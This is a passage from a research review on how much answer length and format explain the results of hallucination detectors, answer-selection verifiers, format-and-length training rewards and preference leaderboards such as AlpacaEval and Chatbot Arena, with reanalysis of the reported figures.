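With ROUGE labels, the length of a single answer scores higher than every detector, because the labels largely reflect length. Among the detectors, perplexity on NQ-Open had the largest fall, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%.

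ROUGE labels distort scores less when models keep their answers short. For Llama in the few-shot setting, Len scored 0.692 with ROUGE labels and 0.671 with the judge's labels, so bad labels don't fully explain the length signal in the few-shot table.

To isolate the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding facts. On NQ-Open, the measured AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. It also rose on the other two datasets. Repetition can change how a correct answer is labeled. For example, a three-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 2/4, or 0.5, and passes. Repeated once, it has six words, scores 2/7, or 0.29, and is labeled a hallucination. The AUC can therefore rise without any detector getting better at finding false statements.

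Janiak and colleagues also asked three people to grade each of 200 Mistral answers. Agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for the LLM judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. The researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

### When the score and the label share a bias

Wrong labels do not always favour one detector over another. Santilli and colleagues work out when they do. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, their derivation simplifies to

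measured AUC − 0.5 = (true AUC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7. Two detectors with true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would then have measured AUCs of 0.71 and 0.64, so both scores fall but the ranking stays the same.

The ranking can change if the same property affects both the labels and the score. Suppose a model gives four short answers of one length and four long answers of another, and half of each group are right. Length doesn't predict correctness, so its true AUC is 0.5. Now suppose the short answers are labelled accurately but every long answer is labelled wrong. The two answers still labelled correct are both short, while four of the six labelled wrong are long. The measured AUC of "longer means wrong" rises to 0.83.

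Answer length affects many uncertainty scores. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with each added token. Semantic entropy uses the same product unless the researcher adjusts for length. If the labels also penalise length, these scores look better than they are, and scores that treat longer answers as more certain look worse than they are.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers, on four datasets and four models. Two length baselines, token count and character count, were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or similarity between text embeddings, but ranked last when a language model judged correctness. The methods ranked above them included probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled answers to predict correctness from the model's internal activations.

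Length did worse in the study by Santilli and colleagues than in the one by Janiak and colleagues, even though both used LLM judges. One likely reason is that Santilli and colleagues' prompt asked for a single brief but complete sentence, which lets length vary less than a prompt that can produce either one word or a paragraph. They also measured the length of one answer, whereas the strongest length scores in the study by Janiak and colleagues used ten samples.

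An LLM judge does not remove the problem entirely. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model labels the answers and helps detect errors, its mistakes may appear in both the labels and the detector's predictions, inflating the detector's score.

### What length adds to a trained verifier

In Bouke's RAGTruth test, length had an AUC of 0.548, far below the trained verifiers MiniCheck (0.831) and AlignScore (0.791). AlignScore scores how well one text supports another. The test set had 1,591 sentences, 213 of which contained unsupported material.

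Bouke also checked whether cheap features could improve the verifiers. He combined each verifier's score with length and perplexity in a logistic regression, fitted it on separate documents, and applied it to the test sentences:

| Verifier | Alone | With length and perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.798 |
| MiniCheck, full source | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| MiniCheck, source in chunks | 0.792 | 0.792 |
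| AlignScore, source in chunks | 0.765 | 0.770 |
| Inference model, source in chunks | 0.721 | 0.736 |

The weakest verifier improves the most, by 0.015. The two strongest get worse, probably because the weak features reorder sentences that these verifiers had already ranked well. Bouke added length and perplexity together, so the effect of length alone is unknown, but the table gives little evidence that length provides information these verifiers lack.

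He used sentence length as his feature, but the length of the whole answer is more informative. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorted one Llama model's RAGTruth responses into five groups by length. The share with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest.

Much of this could follow from arithmetic. If each sentence has an independent probability p of being unsupported, an answer with n sentences has at least one unsupported sentence with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. In Bouke's sample, about 13% of sentences are unsupported. At that rate, 24% of two-sentence answers and 75% of ten-sentence answers would contain a hallucination, even if sentence length made no difference. Answer length is then a sign of risk, though it can't show which sentence to check. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) allows for this kind of effect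 by modeling how answer quality changes with length, so that it keeps the meaningful part of the length trend when it subtracts the rest from uncertainty scores.

### Trained detectors that a simple rule can match

Some trained detectors do little better on whole RAGTruth answers than a simple rule based only on the task. The benchmark mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and writing text from structured data in JSON. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses on the data-writing task, 52% on questions and 46% on summaries. The paper therefore tested a rule that labels every data-writing response a hallucination and every other response faithful.

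The rule, which scores each response only by its task, had an AUC of 0.712. Two trained probes that read the model's hidden states, SEP and SAPLMA, scored 0.714 and 0.704. Like a surface feature of the answer, the task doesn't show whether a particular answer is true. Within a single task, the rule gives every response the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. When Dubanowska and colleagues ran SAPLMA themselves, it scored 0.749 on the three tasks together and between 0.55 and 0.60 on each one. Their own logistic regression on hidden states scored 0.795 overall and between 0.64 and 0.69 within tasks. Trained probes therefore detect something besides the task, but much less than their overall scores suggest.

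The same mixture of tasks can't explain MiniCheck's result. A rule that flags every data-writing sentence would have an AUC of about 0.59, based on the number of unsupported sentences Bouke reports for each task. That is better than sentence length but far below MiniCheck's 0.831.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors, most of them based on hidden states or repeated sampling. On RAGTruth, all 22 had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and a new trained probe called DRIFT both reached about 0.91. The paper treats this as genuine detection because a text-similarity baseline scored about 0.5 there. But that baseline does not measure length, and two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval, where answer length nearly determines the label. Without a length baseline on the same 500 items, it is hard to know how much of the 0.91 comes from detecting hallucinations.

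### Chest X-rays

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) report one of the strongest results for length as a hallucination detector. They gave 856 chest X-rays to six vision-language models, which take images and text as input. In three separate requests per image, they asked each model to describe all findings, say whether a particular finding was present, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations), for a total of 15,408 answers. A keyword program counted an answer as hallucinated if it named a finding absent from the radiologist's report or left out one that the report included.

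A model that predicted hallucination from answer length alone had an AUC of 0.843. Adding the answer's stated confidence, the type of request and the complexity of the case raised it to 0.858. Wang and Li conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk. But they did not test a trained verifier, and none of the added features involves checking the answer against the image. The type of request largely determines the length, so adding it provided little new information.

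The reported AUC for the raw character count is lower, at 0.782. A logistic regression with length as its only input normally ranks answers in the same order as length itself, so the two AUCs probably come from different sets of answers or different forms of the length feature.

Much of the signal in answer length comes from mixing the three types of request. Among the five models that generate free text, answers about a particular finding averaged 299 characters and had hallucination rates between 21% and 65%, depending on the model. Differential diagnoses averaged 1,876 characters, and at least 96% of those from each model contained a hallucination. A length rule therefore scores higher on the mixed set partly because it separates the types of request. When each type was scored separately, the rule's AUC was 0.789 for differential diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for questions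 about a particular finding. Long answers are also more likely to be labeled as hallucinated because an answer that names more findings is more likely to name a wrong one.

A hospital could still use length to choose which answers a radiologist reviews first. But a system that flagged only long answers would do no better than chance on direct questions about a single finding.

### Detection when lengths match

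Some benchmarks make it impossible to tell how much a detector depends on length. PHANTOM, a test based on company filings, has 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that the hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Every hallucinated answer has at least 28 words, while half of the faithful ones have 25 or fewer. The reported quartiles imply that treating longer answers as more likely to be hallucinated gives an AUC of at least about 0.69.

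*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) removed this advantage by matching faithful and hallucinated answers of similar length. Across four models and two datasets, length alone scored 0.50 to 0.53, while perplexity scored 0.81 to 0.91. The best of three other methods, which included the trained detector LettuceDetect, scored 0.68 to 0.84. These detectors therefore use information that length does not contain.

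The test favoured perplexity, however, because the false answers came from models instructed to make one small unsupported change, such as a different name or date, which looks improbable next to the source passage. On 875 RAGTruth answers with naturally occurring errors, perplexity's average AUC was only 0.584. It also failed for two combinations of model and dataset when only one passage was retrieved, with AUCs of 0.285 and 0.200, because the models confidently filled the gaps from memory. On naturally occurring errors, then, perplexity has at best a modest lead over length, while verifiers such as MiniCheck, which compare each sentence with the full source, have a large one.

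## Can length and format stand in for a verifier on mathematics and code?

On mathematics, length can be a good way to choose among several answers to the same problem, at least when they come from a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The shortest answer from such a model is right nearly as often as the most common one. Comparisons with trained verifiers are rarer and give mixed results. In one, simple rules scored within a point or two of the verifier, but in another the verifier did clearly better. There is much less evidence on code.

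### Picking the shortest answer

In *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025), Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues had three reasoning models attempt each problem five times. The mathematics problems were 400 questions from AIME, an American high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench, where a solution must pass a set of tests.

| Benchmark | Choice of answer | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini | Qwen3-32B |
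|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Single attempt | 85.0% | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| AIME | Shortest | 89.0% | 85.2% | 92.5% |
| AIME | Majority vote | 89.2% | 86.2% | 93.0% |
| AIME | Longest | 78.2% | 74.9% | 85.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Single attempt | 76.5% | 69.5% | 78.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Shortest | 79.2% | 69.2% | 79.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Longest | 76.5% | 66.8% | 76.8% |

On AIME, choosing the shortest answer scores within one point of majority vote for every model, and for DeepSeek-R1 the difference is a single problem. It also takes less compute, because a developer can run five attempts in parallel and stop the other four as soon as one finishes, whereas a majority vote needs all five to finish. Choosing the shortest answer also works with two attempts, which is too few for a meaningful vote.

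Majority voting doesn't work on code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Choosing the shortest program beat a single attempt by 2.7 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.9 for Qwen3-32B, but was 0.3 points worse for Grok-3-mini. Dinardi and colleagues did not test a trained verifier on code. The nearest comparison uses Frick and colleagues' pairs of programming responses. Preferring the shorter response in each pair would have beaten almost every reward model, but only if the choice of shorter over longer was made after seeing the labels.

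Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, drew 20 answers per question. These are the average scores on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each:

| Model | Random answer | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 47.7% | 63.4% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 55.5% | 60.0% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% |
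| R1-670B | 78.2% | 83.3% | 58.9% |

The comparison excludes answers that hit the token limit before the model finished thinking. Those answers are long and usually wrong, so including them would probably have widened the gap between the shortest and longest answers.

The advantage is smaller outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the shortest answer scored 1.0 to 4.0 points higher than a random one for three of the models and 0.4 lower for R1-670B. Voting also improves more with extra samples than choosing the shortest answer does. In three of the four models, the majority vote was worse than the shortest answer with few samples but better with more. Hassid and colleagues got the best results by taking a vote among the three answers that finished first.

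Smaller reasoning models produce similar results on mathematics. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested four on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, choosing the shortest answer scored 66.7%, compared with 55.0% for a single attempt and 76.7% for a majority vote. The majority vote beat the shortest answer for three models and tied with it for the fourth.

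On GPQA Diamond, Guha and colleagues found that the shortest answer beat a single attempt by about 2 points for two models but lost by 2.8 and 9.1 points for the other two. Their majority vote scored only 25% to 30%, close to random guessing among four options and far below single attempts. A vote over dozens of answers should not do that badly. One possible cause is that the order of the options changed between runs, so votes for the same letter could be for different answers. The shortest answer's large lead over voting is therefore weak evidence.

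All three studies compare length with voting, which needs no training, so they can't show that length matches a trained verifier. They do show that length is a useful baseline for choosing answers.

### The direct test on mathematics

Li and Zhu made that comparison for the verifier introduced earlier, which reads the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer. They used four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four benchmarks: GSM8K, AIME, and two other sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. In each of the 16 settings, the model wrote eight answers per problem, and Li and Zhu compared the verifier's choice with the choices of seven scorers that need little compute. The verifier beat the best of the seven in 12 settings, tied it in 2 and lost to it in 2. Its average lead was 0.6 points.

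Most of the cheap scorers that came out on top were not shortcut baselines:

| Best cheap scorer | Kind | Settings | Verifier's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest answer | Shortcut baseline | 3 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| Fewest reasoning steps | Shortcut baseline | 1 | 0.6 |
| Total log-probability | Confidence score | 7 | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| Entropy (average or variance) | Confidence score | 5 | −0.4 to 2.4 |

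Li and Zhu split the text at line breaks and punctuation to count reasoning steps. Entropy here measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

Total log-probability is a confidence score, but it also partly measures length, because each added token lowers it. Some of its seven wins may therefore be partly due to shorter answers scoring higher.

A length rule beat every confidence score in four of the 16 settings: the 4B model on GSM8K (92.2% against the verifier's 92.6%), the 14B model on MATH-500 (87.6% against 87.8%), the 4B model on AIME (18.6% for both) and the 14B model on OlympiadBench (52.5% against 53.1%). In the other 12, length did no better than the best confidence score, so the verifier beat every length rule in at least 12 settings. It tied with the shortest answer in one, and the result in the remaining three is unclear from the published figures.

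Li and Zhu point out that choosing the best of seven scorers after seeing the results favours the shortcut baselines. If all seven were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the best would score about 1.35 standard errors above their true accuracy by luck. The real advantage is smaller because the scorers choose from the same answers and often agree, but a developer who had to pick one scorer in advance would not have this advantage. The verifier had a different advantage, since it trained on other problems from the same benchmark.

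### How much of the difference is noise?

The size of the test sets limits what these small differences can show. If a system's accuracy on n problems is p, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For the verifier's 92.6% on 819 GSM8K problems, that is √(0.926 × 0.074 / 819), or 0.9 points. For its 18.6% on 70 AIME problems, it is 4.7 points. The same calculation for all 16 settings gives these ranges:

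| Benchmark | Test problems | Standard error (points) | Largest gap between verifier and best cheap scorer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 819 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 2.4 |
| MATH-500 | 350 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 0.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 523 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| AIME | 70 | 3.4 to 4.9 | 1.7 |

Only the 2.4-point gap for the smallest model on GSM8K is larger than the standard error. The verifier's worst loss, 1.6 points on AIME, is about one problem.

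This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both systems chose from the same eight answers. Only problems that exactly one system got right affect the difference between their scores. If those make up a share d of the n problems, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d / n). If d is 6%, the standard error is 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on AIME. The 2.4-point lead would then be hard to explain by chance, but the half-point differences could still easily be due to chance.

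The settings together give stronger evidence for the verifier than any single setting does. If the verifier and the best simple scorer were equally good, the verifier would win at least 12 of 14 untied settings less than 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence because the four models worked on the same problems, so the settings are not independent. The verifier seems slightly better than the best simple scorer, but the difference is too small to measure in most settings.

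This verifier has only about 2 million parameters, so nearly matching it does not mean nearly matching the best one available. Li and Zhu report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a trained verifier thousands of times larger, remained ahead on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME. However, the text-only verifier described earlier scored 82.2% on GSM8K, a point below the best simple scorer with the same model (83.2%), so training a verifier does not guarantee that it will beat a simple scorer.

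This test also differs from the studies of the shortest-answer rule, because Li and Zhu ran Qwen3 with its thinking mode off, while the rule has done best with models that think at length. They also tested their verifier on two thinking models, where it selected a right answer on MATH-500 83.7% and 87.0% of the time, but they gave no length scores for comparison.

### A clearer win for the verifier

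*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* compares a trained verifier with length on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its thinking. The verifier is a second language model, trained to reconstruct the reasoning from the question and the answer. It scores a candidate by the probability it assigns to the candidate's reasoning, given the candidate's answer. It is also trained to assign higher probabilities to reasoning that led to a right answer than to reasoning that led to a wrong one.

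With 32 samples per question, and only questions that had both right and wrong samples, the results were:

| Choice of answer | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Model's own confidence | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Random | 56.1% | 63.8% |

On Countdown, picking the shortest answer closes 70% of the gap between random and perfect performance, and the verifier closes 93%. On GSM8K, the figures are 17% and 35%. The verifier beats the shortest answer by 10 points on 3,483 Countdown problems and by 6.6 points on 472 GSM8K problems. Each lead is more than three times the standard error of either score. The verifier's 1.1-point lead over the majority vote on GSM8K could be noise.

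The verifier also beat the length rule when both could stop sampling early. The length rule accepted the first answer below a set number of tokens, and the verifier accepted the first answer above a set score. At an average of about four samples per Countdown problem, the verifier chose a correct answer 96.2% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the length rule.

Length predicts correctness well on Countdown because of how the task works. The player must combine four numbers to reach a target, and a model that hasn't found the solution keeps trying combinations. The experiment also capped reasoning at 600 tokens, so a model still searching at the cap had failed. Long reasoning is therefore a strong sign of failure, but the verifier still captured much that length alone didn't.

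### Why a reasoning model's shorter answers are more often right

The difference in length between right and wrong answers depends on the type of model. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sampled at least 100 answers per question and, for each question, subtracted the average length of the right answers from that of the wrong ones. They dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Reasoning models' wrong answers were longer than their right ones, especially on hard problems. The gap was small for general-purpose models, except for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AIME. However, these gaps are absolute, and reasoning models write far longer answers, so the same percentage difference would produce a larger gap for them.

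Comparing the lengths of answers to the same question matters here because models take longer on hard questions. Hassid and colleagues sorted mathematics questions into thirds by how often each model solved them. R1-32B's thinking averaged 5,300 tokens on the easiest third and 15,700 on the hardest. In the middle third, its right answers averaged 10,900 tokens and its wrong ones 17,300. In the hardest third, the averages were closer, at 14,400 and 15,800. On the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, all four models' right answers were as long as their wrong ones or slightly longer, which fits the weak results of the shortest-answer rule on GPQA.

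One explanation is that a model on the wrong track keeps changing its approach. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark such a change. R1-32B used an average of 95 of these words in right answers and 352 in wrong ones. Longer answers contain more of these words, so the researchers also compared answers of similar length. Right answers still had fewer in almost every case, with R1-670B on mathematics as the exception. Changes of approach therefore seem to provide information about correctness that length does not.

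Uncertainty may make answers longer even when they are right. Dinardi and colleagues measured the density of hedging words, such as "maybe", in pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. The longer solution had the higher density in 58% to 67% of AIME pairs, depending on the model, and in 64% to 68% of LiveCodeBench pairs. If length and hedging were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%. The two are linked, but only weakly, and the link doesn't show that uncertainty makes the wrong answers long.

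Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict correctness from such words. They report F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for two models and call the results promising. F1 combines the share of answers labeled correct that are correct with the share of correct answers that the classifier labels correct. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were correct, because a program that labels every answer correct has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share that are. That program would reach 0.75 if 60% of the answers were correct and 0.86 if 76% were, so the classifier may have learned very little.

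Neither explanation accounts for why general-purpose models should be different, but a third does, based on how developers train reasoning models. The usual methods reward right answers and penalize wrong ones, and the training formula divides both the reward and the penalty by the answer's length. A penalty of 1 is 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens but 0.0001 over 10,000. Writing more therefore reduces the per-token penalty when the model is likely to be wrong, and writing less increases the per-token reward when it is likely to be right. General-purpose models haven't had this training.

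Dinardi and colleagues take this argument from earlier work and do not test it. A proper test would train the same model with and without the division by length. The theory does not easily explain the distilled models, which learned by imitating other models' written reasoning, without rewards of their own. Shorter answers from one of these models, R1-32B, are still more often right. It may have acquired this pattern from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning it was trained to imitate.

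Forcing a model to be brief does not make it more accurate. Short answers are a sign that the model found a solution easily, and cutting the text doesn't make the solution easier to find. Guha and colleagues removed words such as "wait" and the self-checking around them from their training examples, which cut the average example from 11,593 tokens to 328. The resulting model averaged 26.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for a model trained on the full examples. Milder changes have small effects in both directions. When Hassid and colleagues trained a 32B model on the shortest of ten answers to each question instead of a random one, its mathematics average rose from 56.3% to 57.9%. Guha and colleagues tried a similar selection, and their mathematics average fell from 64.8% to 63.7%, which is within the error.

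### Rewarding format and length in training

Developers also use verifiers during training. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them against the known solution, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, replaced this check with a reward that doesn't use the known solution.

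The format part gives 1 point if a program can read the final answer as a mathematical expression in the expected layout, and 0 otherwise. The length part depends on x, the answer's length as a fraction of the 3,072-token limit. With the default settings it is

1 − (1 − 2x)² for x up to 0.5, and 1 − 2(2x − 1)² above that.

An answer at half the length limit gets a full point, one at three quarters of the limit gets 0.5, and one at the limit loses a point. The rule favours medium-length answers over the shortest ones. A badly formatted answer can't score above 0.

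Xin and colleagues trained six models this way and compared them with the same models trained on the correct solutions. The scores are averages over MATH-500 and two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The last column is the gain from format and length divided by the gain from correct solutions.

| Model | Before training | Correct solutions | Format and length | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
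| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 43.5 | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 56.8 | 123% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B variant | 18.7 | 38.7 | 35.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 105% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 31.8 | 88% |

Xin and colleagues give a narrower range, 92% to 107%, because they take the ratio of final scores, which include what each model could do before training. The differences are also noisy because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and counts for a third of the average, so each problem is worth 1.1 points. Two AIME problems account for 2.2 of the 3.8 points by which format and length beat correct solutions on the 7B model.

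A reward based only on length and format can work because these models could already solve many of the problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the 7B model found at least one right answer on 94.0% of MATH-500 before training and 94.4% after training with either reward. Training mainly improved its chance of getting a problem right in one attempt. More than 85% of the total improvement came in roughly the first 15 training steps, when the model was mostly learning the format.

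Some of the improvement may come from making answers easier to grade. On MATH-500, training on format alone raised the 7B model's share of well-formatted answers from 87.3% to 96.3% and its accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. If the grader counted badly formatted answers as wrong, about 71% of the well-formatted ones were right before training. At that same rate, the extra 9 points of well-formatted answers would add 6.4 points of accuracy, about three quarters of the gain.

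The same figures show why a good training reward can be a poor verifier. Under that assumption, a rule that prefers well-formatted answers has an AUC of 0.67 on the untrained model's answers, because a third of the wrong ones are badly formatted. After training, the model formats nearly every answer properly, so format is less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the rule's AUC falls to 0.56.

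The results on code are uneven. After training on mathematics alone, the 7B model rewarded for format and length scored 52.4% on HumanEvalPlus, a set of programming tasks, the same as before training. Its score on MBPPPlus, a similar set, rose from 40.5% to 50.0%, slightly below the 52.6% from training on correct solutions. Its score on CruxEval, which asks what a given program will output, rose from 27.5% to 57.6%, while training on correct solutions lowered the score to 20.9%. Xin and colleagues did not train any model on code with these rewards.

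### Random rewards

One objection is that some models improve under almost any reward, as *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) showed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards thus produced nearly three quarters of the gain on a model that Xin and colleagues also used. Most of the benefit disappeared on AIME 2025, and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse.

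Researchers disagree about the reason. The model may have seen the test problems in training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random, format-only and deliberately wrong rewards all prompt Qwen models to retrieve memorized answers.

Another possibility is clipping, a limit in the training algorithm on how far one update can change the model. When rewards are random, clipping may reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well for Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work that disputes this explanation, on the grounds that the effect of clipping is too small and that some other models improve too.

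The prompt also affects accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to it, and that some experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Leaving it out can lower the starting score and make the later gain look larger. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and its final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the strings.

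Xin and colleagues answer two of these objections with results that neither clipping nor memorised answers can easily explain. When they switched clipping off, the 7B model still reached 55.0, compared with 56.8 with clipping on and 36.6 without training. They also tested the model on three benchmarks it was unlikely to have seen, including AIME 2025. Its average there rose from 5.2 to 18.8 when it was trained with format and length, and to 16.3 when it was trained with correct solutions.

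But their experiments do not include a random reward, so they can't show how much of Qwen's gain depends on what the reward measures. Training the Qwen models on the same problems with random rewards would show whether rewarding format and length works any better. The other model families offer better evidence that length contributes something. On the Llama variant, rewarding format alone raised the average from 18.7 to 30.4, adding length raised it to 35.7, and rewarding correct solutions raised it to 38.7. On Mathstral-7B, which started at 23.6, the corresponding scores were 27.7, 31.8 and 32.9.

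## How much of a preference ranking is length and formatting?

Length has a moderate effect on preference votes, and formatting adds little beyond it. On the voting site Chatbot Arena in 2024, a clearly longer response beat an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. Adjusting for length and formatting together dropped one model twelve places in the ranking. Asking for more detailed answers could shift an LLM judge's scores much more. Some reward models usually prefer a wrong answer to a right one if the wrong one is longer or better formatted.

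### Rankings built from pairwise votes

Most chat requests have no answer key, so many leaderboards rank models by preference instead. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a visitor types a request, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge instead of a person. For each of 805 fixed instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with a baseline response, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Arena-Hard-Auto works similarly, with 500 instructions and an older version of GPT-4 as the baseline.

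Models on Chatbot Arena face different opponents, so a model's plain win rate would depend on which opponents it faced. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, but with one strength β for each model instead of one score for each response.

A logistic regression finds the models' strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. A lead of 0.2 in strength gives model A a 55% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. If voters favour long responses, a model that writes them gets a higher strength, whether or not its responses are more accurate.

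### Asking for longer answers

Changing one line of the prompt used to change AlpacaEval scores dramatically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. These are the win rates before and after the correction for length that they went on to develop:

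| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo's standard score is 50% because its answers were compared with its own. Before the correction, asking Claude 2.1 for detail moved it from a tie with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to a lead of almost nine points. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, so bias may not explain the whole change. But a benchmark meant to compare models shouldn't depend so heavily on one line of the prompt.

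AlpacaEval did not initially correct for its judge's known bias towards longer responses, because people had shown similar preferences in the data its creators analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers had a reason to exploit this bias, and the original comparison with people was no longer a safe basis for ignoring length.

### How the length correction works

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference between model m and baseline b on instruction x. The log-odds that m wins are

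(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term is the difference in general quality between the two models. In the second, d is the length of m's response minus that of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ measures how much the judge's preference depends on the length difference. The tanh function levels off, so a response that is already much longer gains little from additional length. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values let the effect of difficulty vary between models.

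To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the second term, the length term, to zero, convert the remaining log-odds into a probability for each instruction, and average the probabilities. Suppose that for one instruction the first and third terms add up to 0.1, φ is 0.5, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.5 × tanh(1), or 0.38, so the predicted chance of winning is 62%, compared with 52% without the length term.

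The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if A scores 60% against B, then B scores 40% against A. Dividing the win rate by length would generally break both properties. The regression estimates each instruction's difficulty once, from all the models together, and then fits the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

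The regression estimates φ from variation in the length gap across instructions. If a model's responses were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. It would probably attribute most of the model's advantage to quality, because the fitting procedure slightly penalizes large values of φ.

The penalty is meant to stop models from raising their corrected win rate by cutting most responses short. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Without the penalty, the corrected win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. With the penalty, the corrected rate was 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

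On ordinary entries, the correction seems to help. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the gain could be partly luck, since the test comparing the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.07. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference did slightly worse, at 0.96, as did averaging separately over longer and shorter responses, at 0.95.

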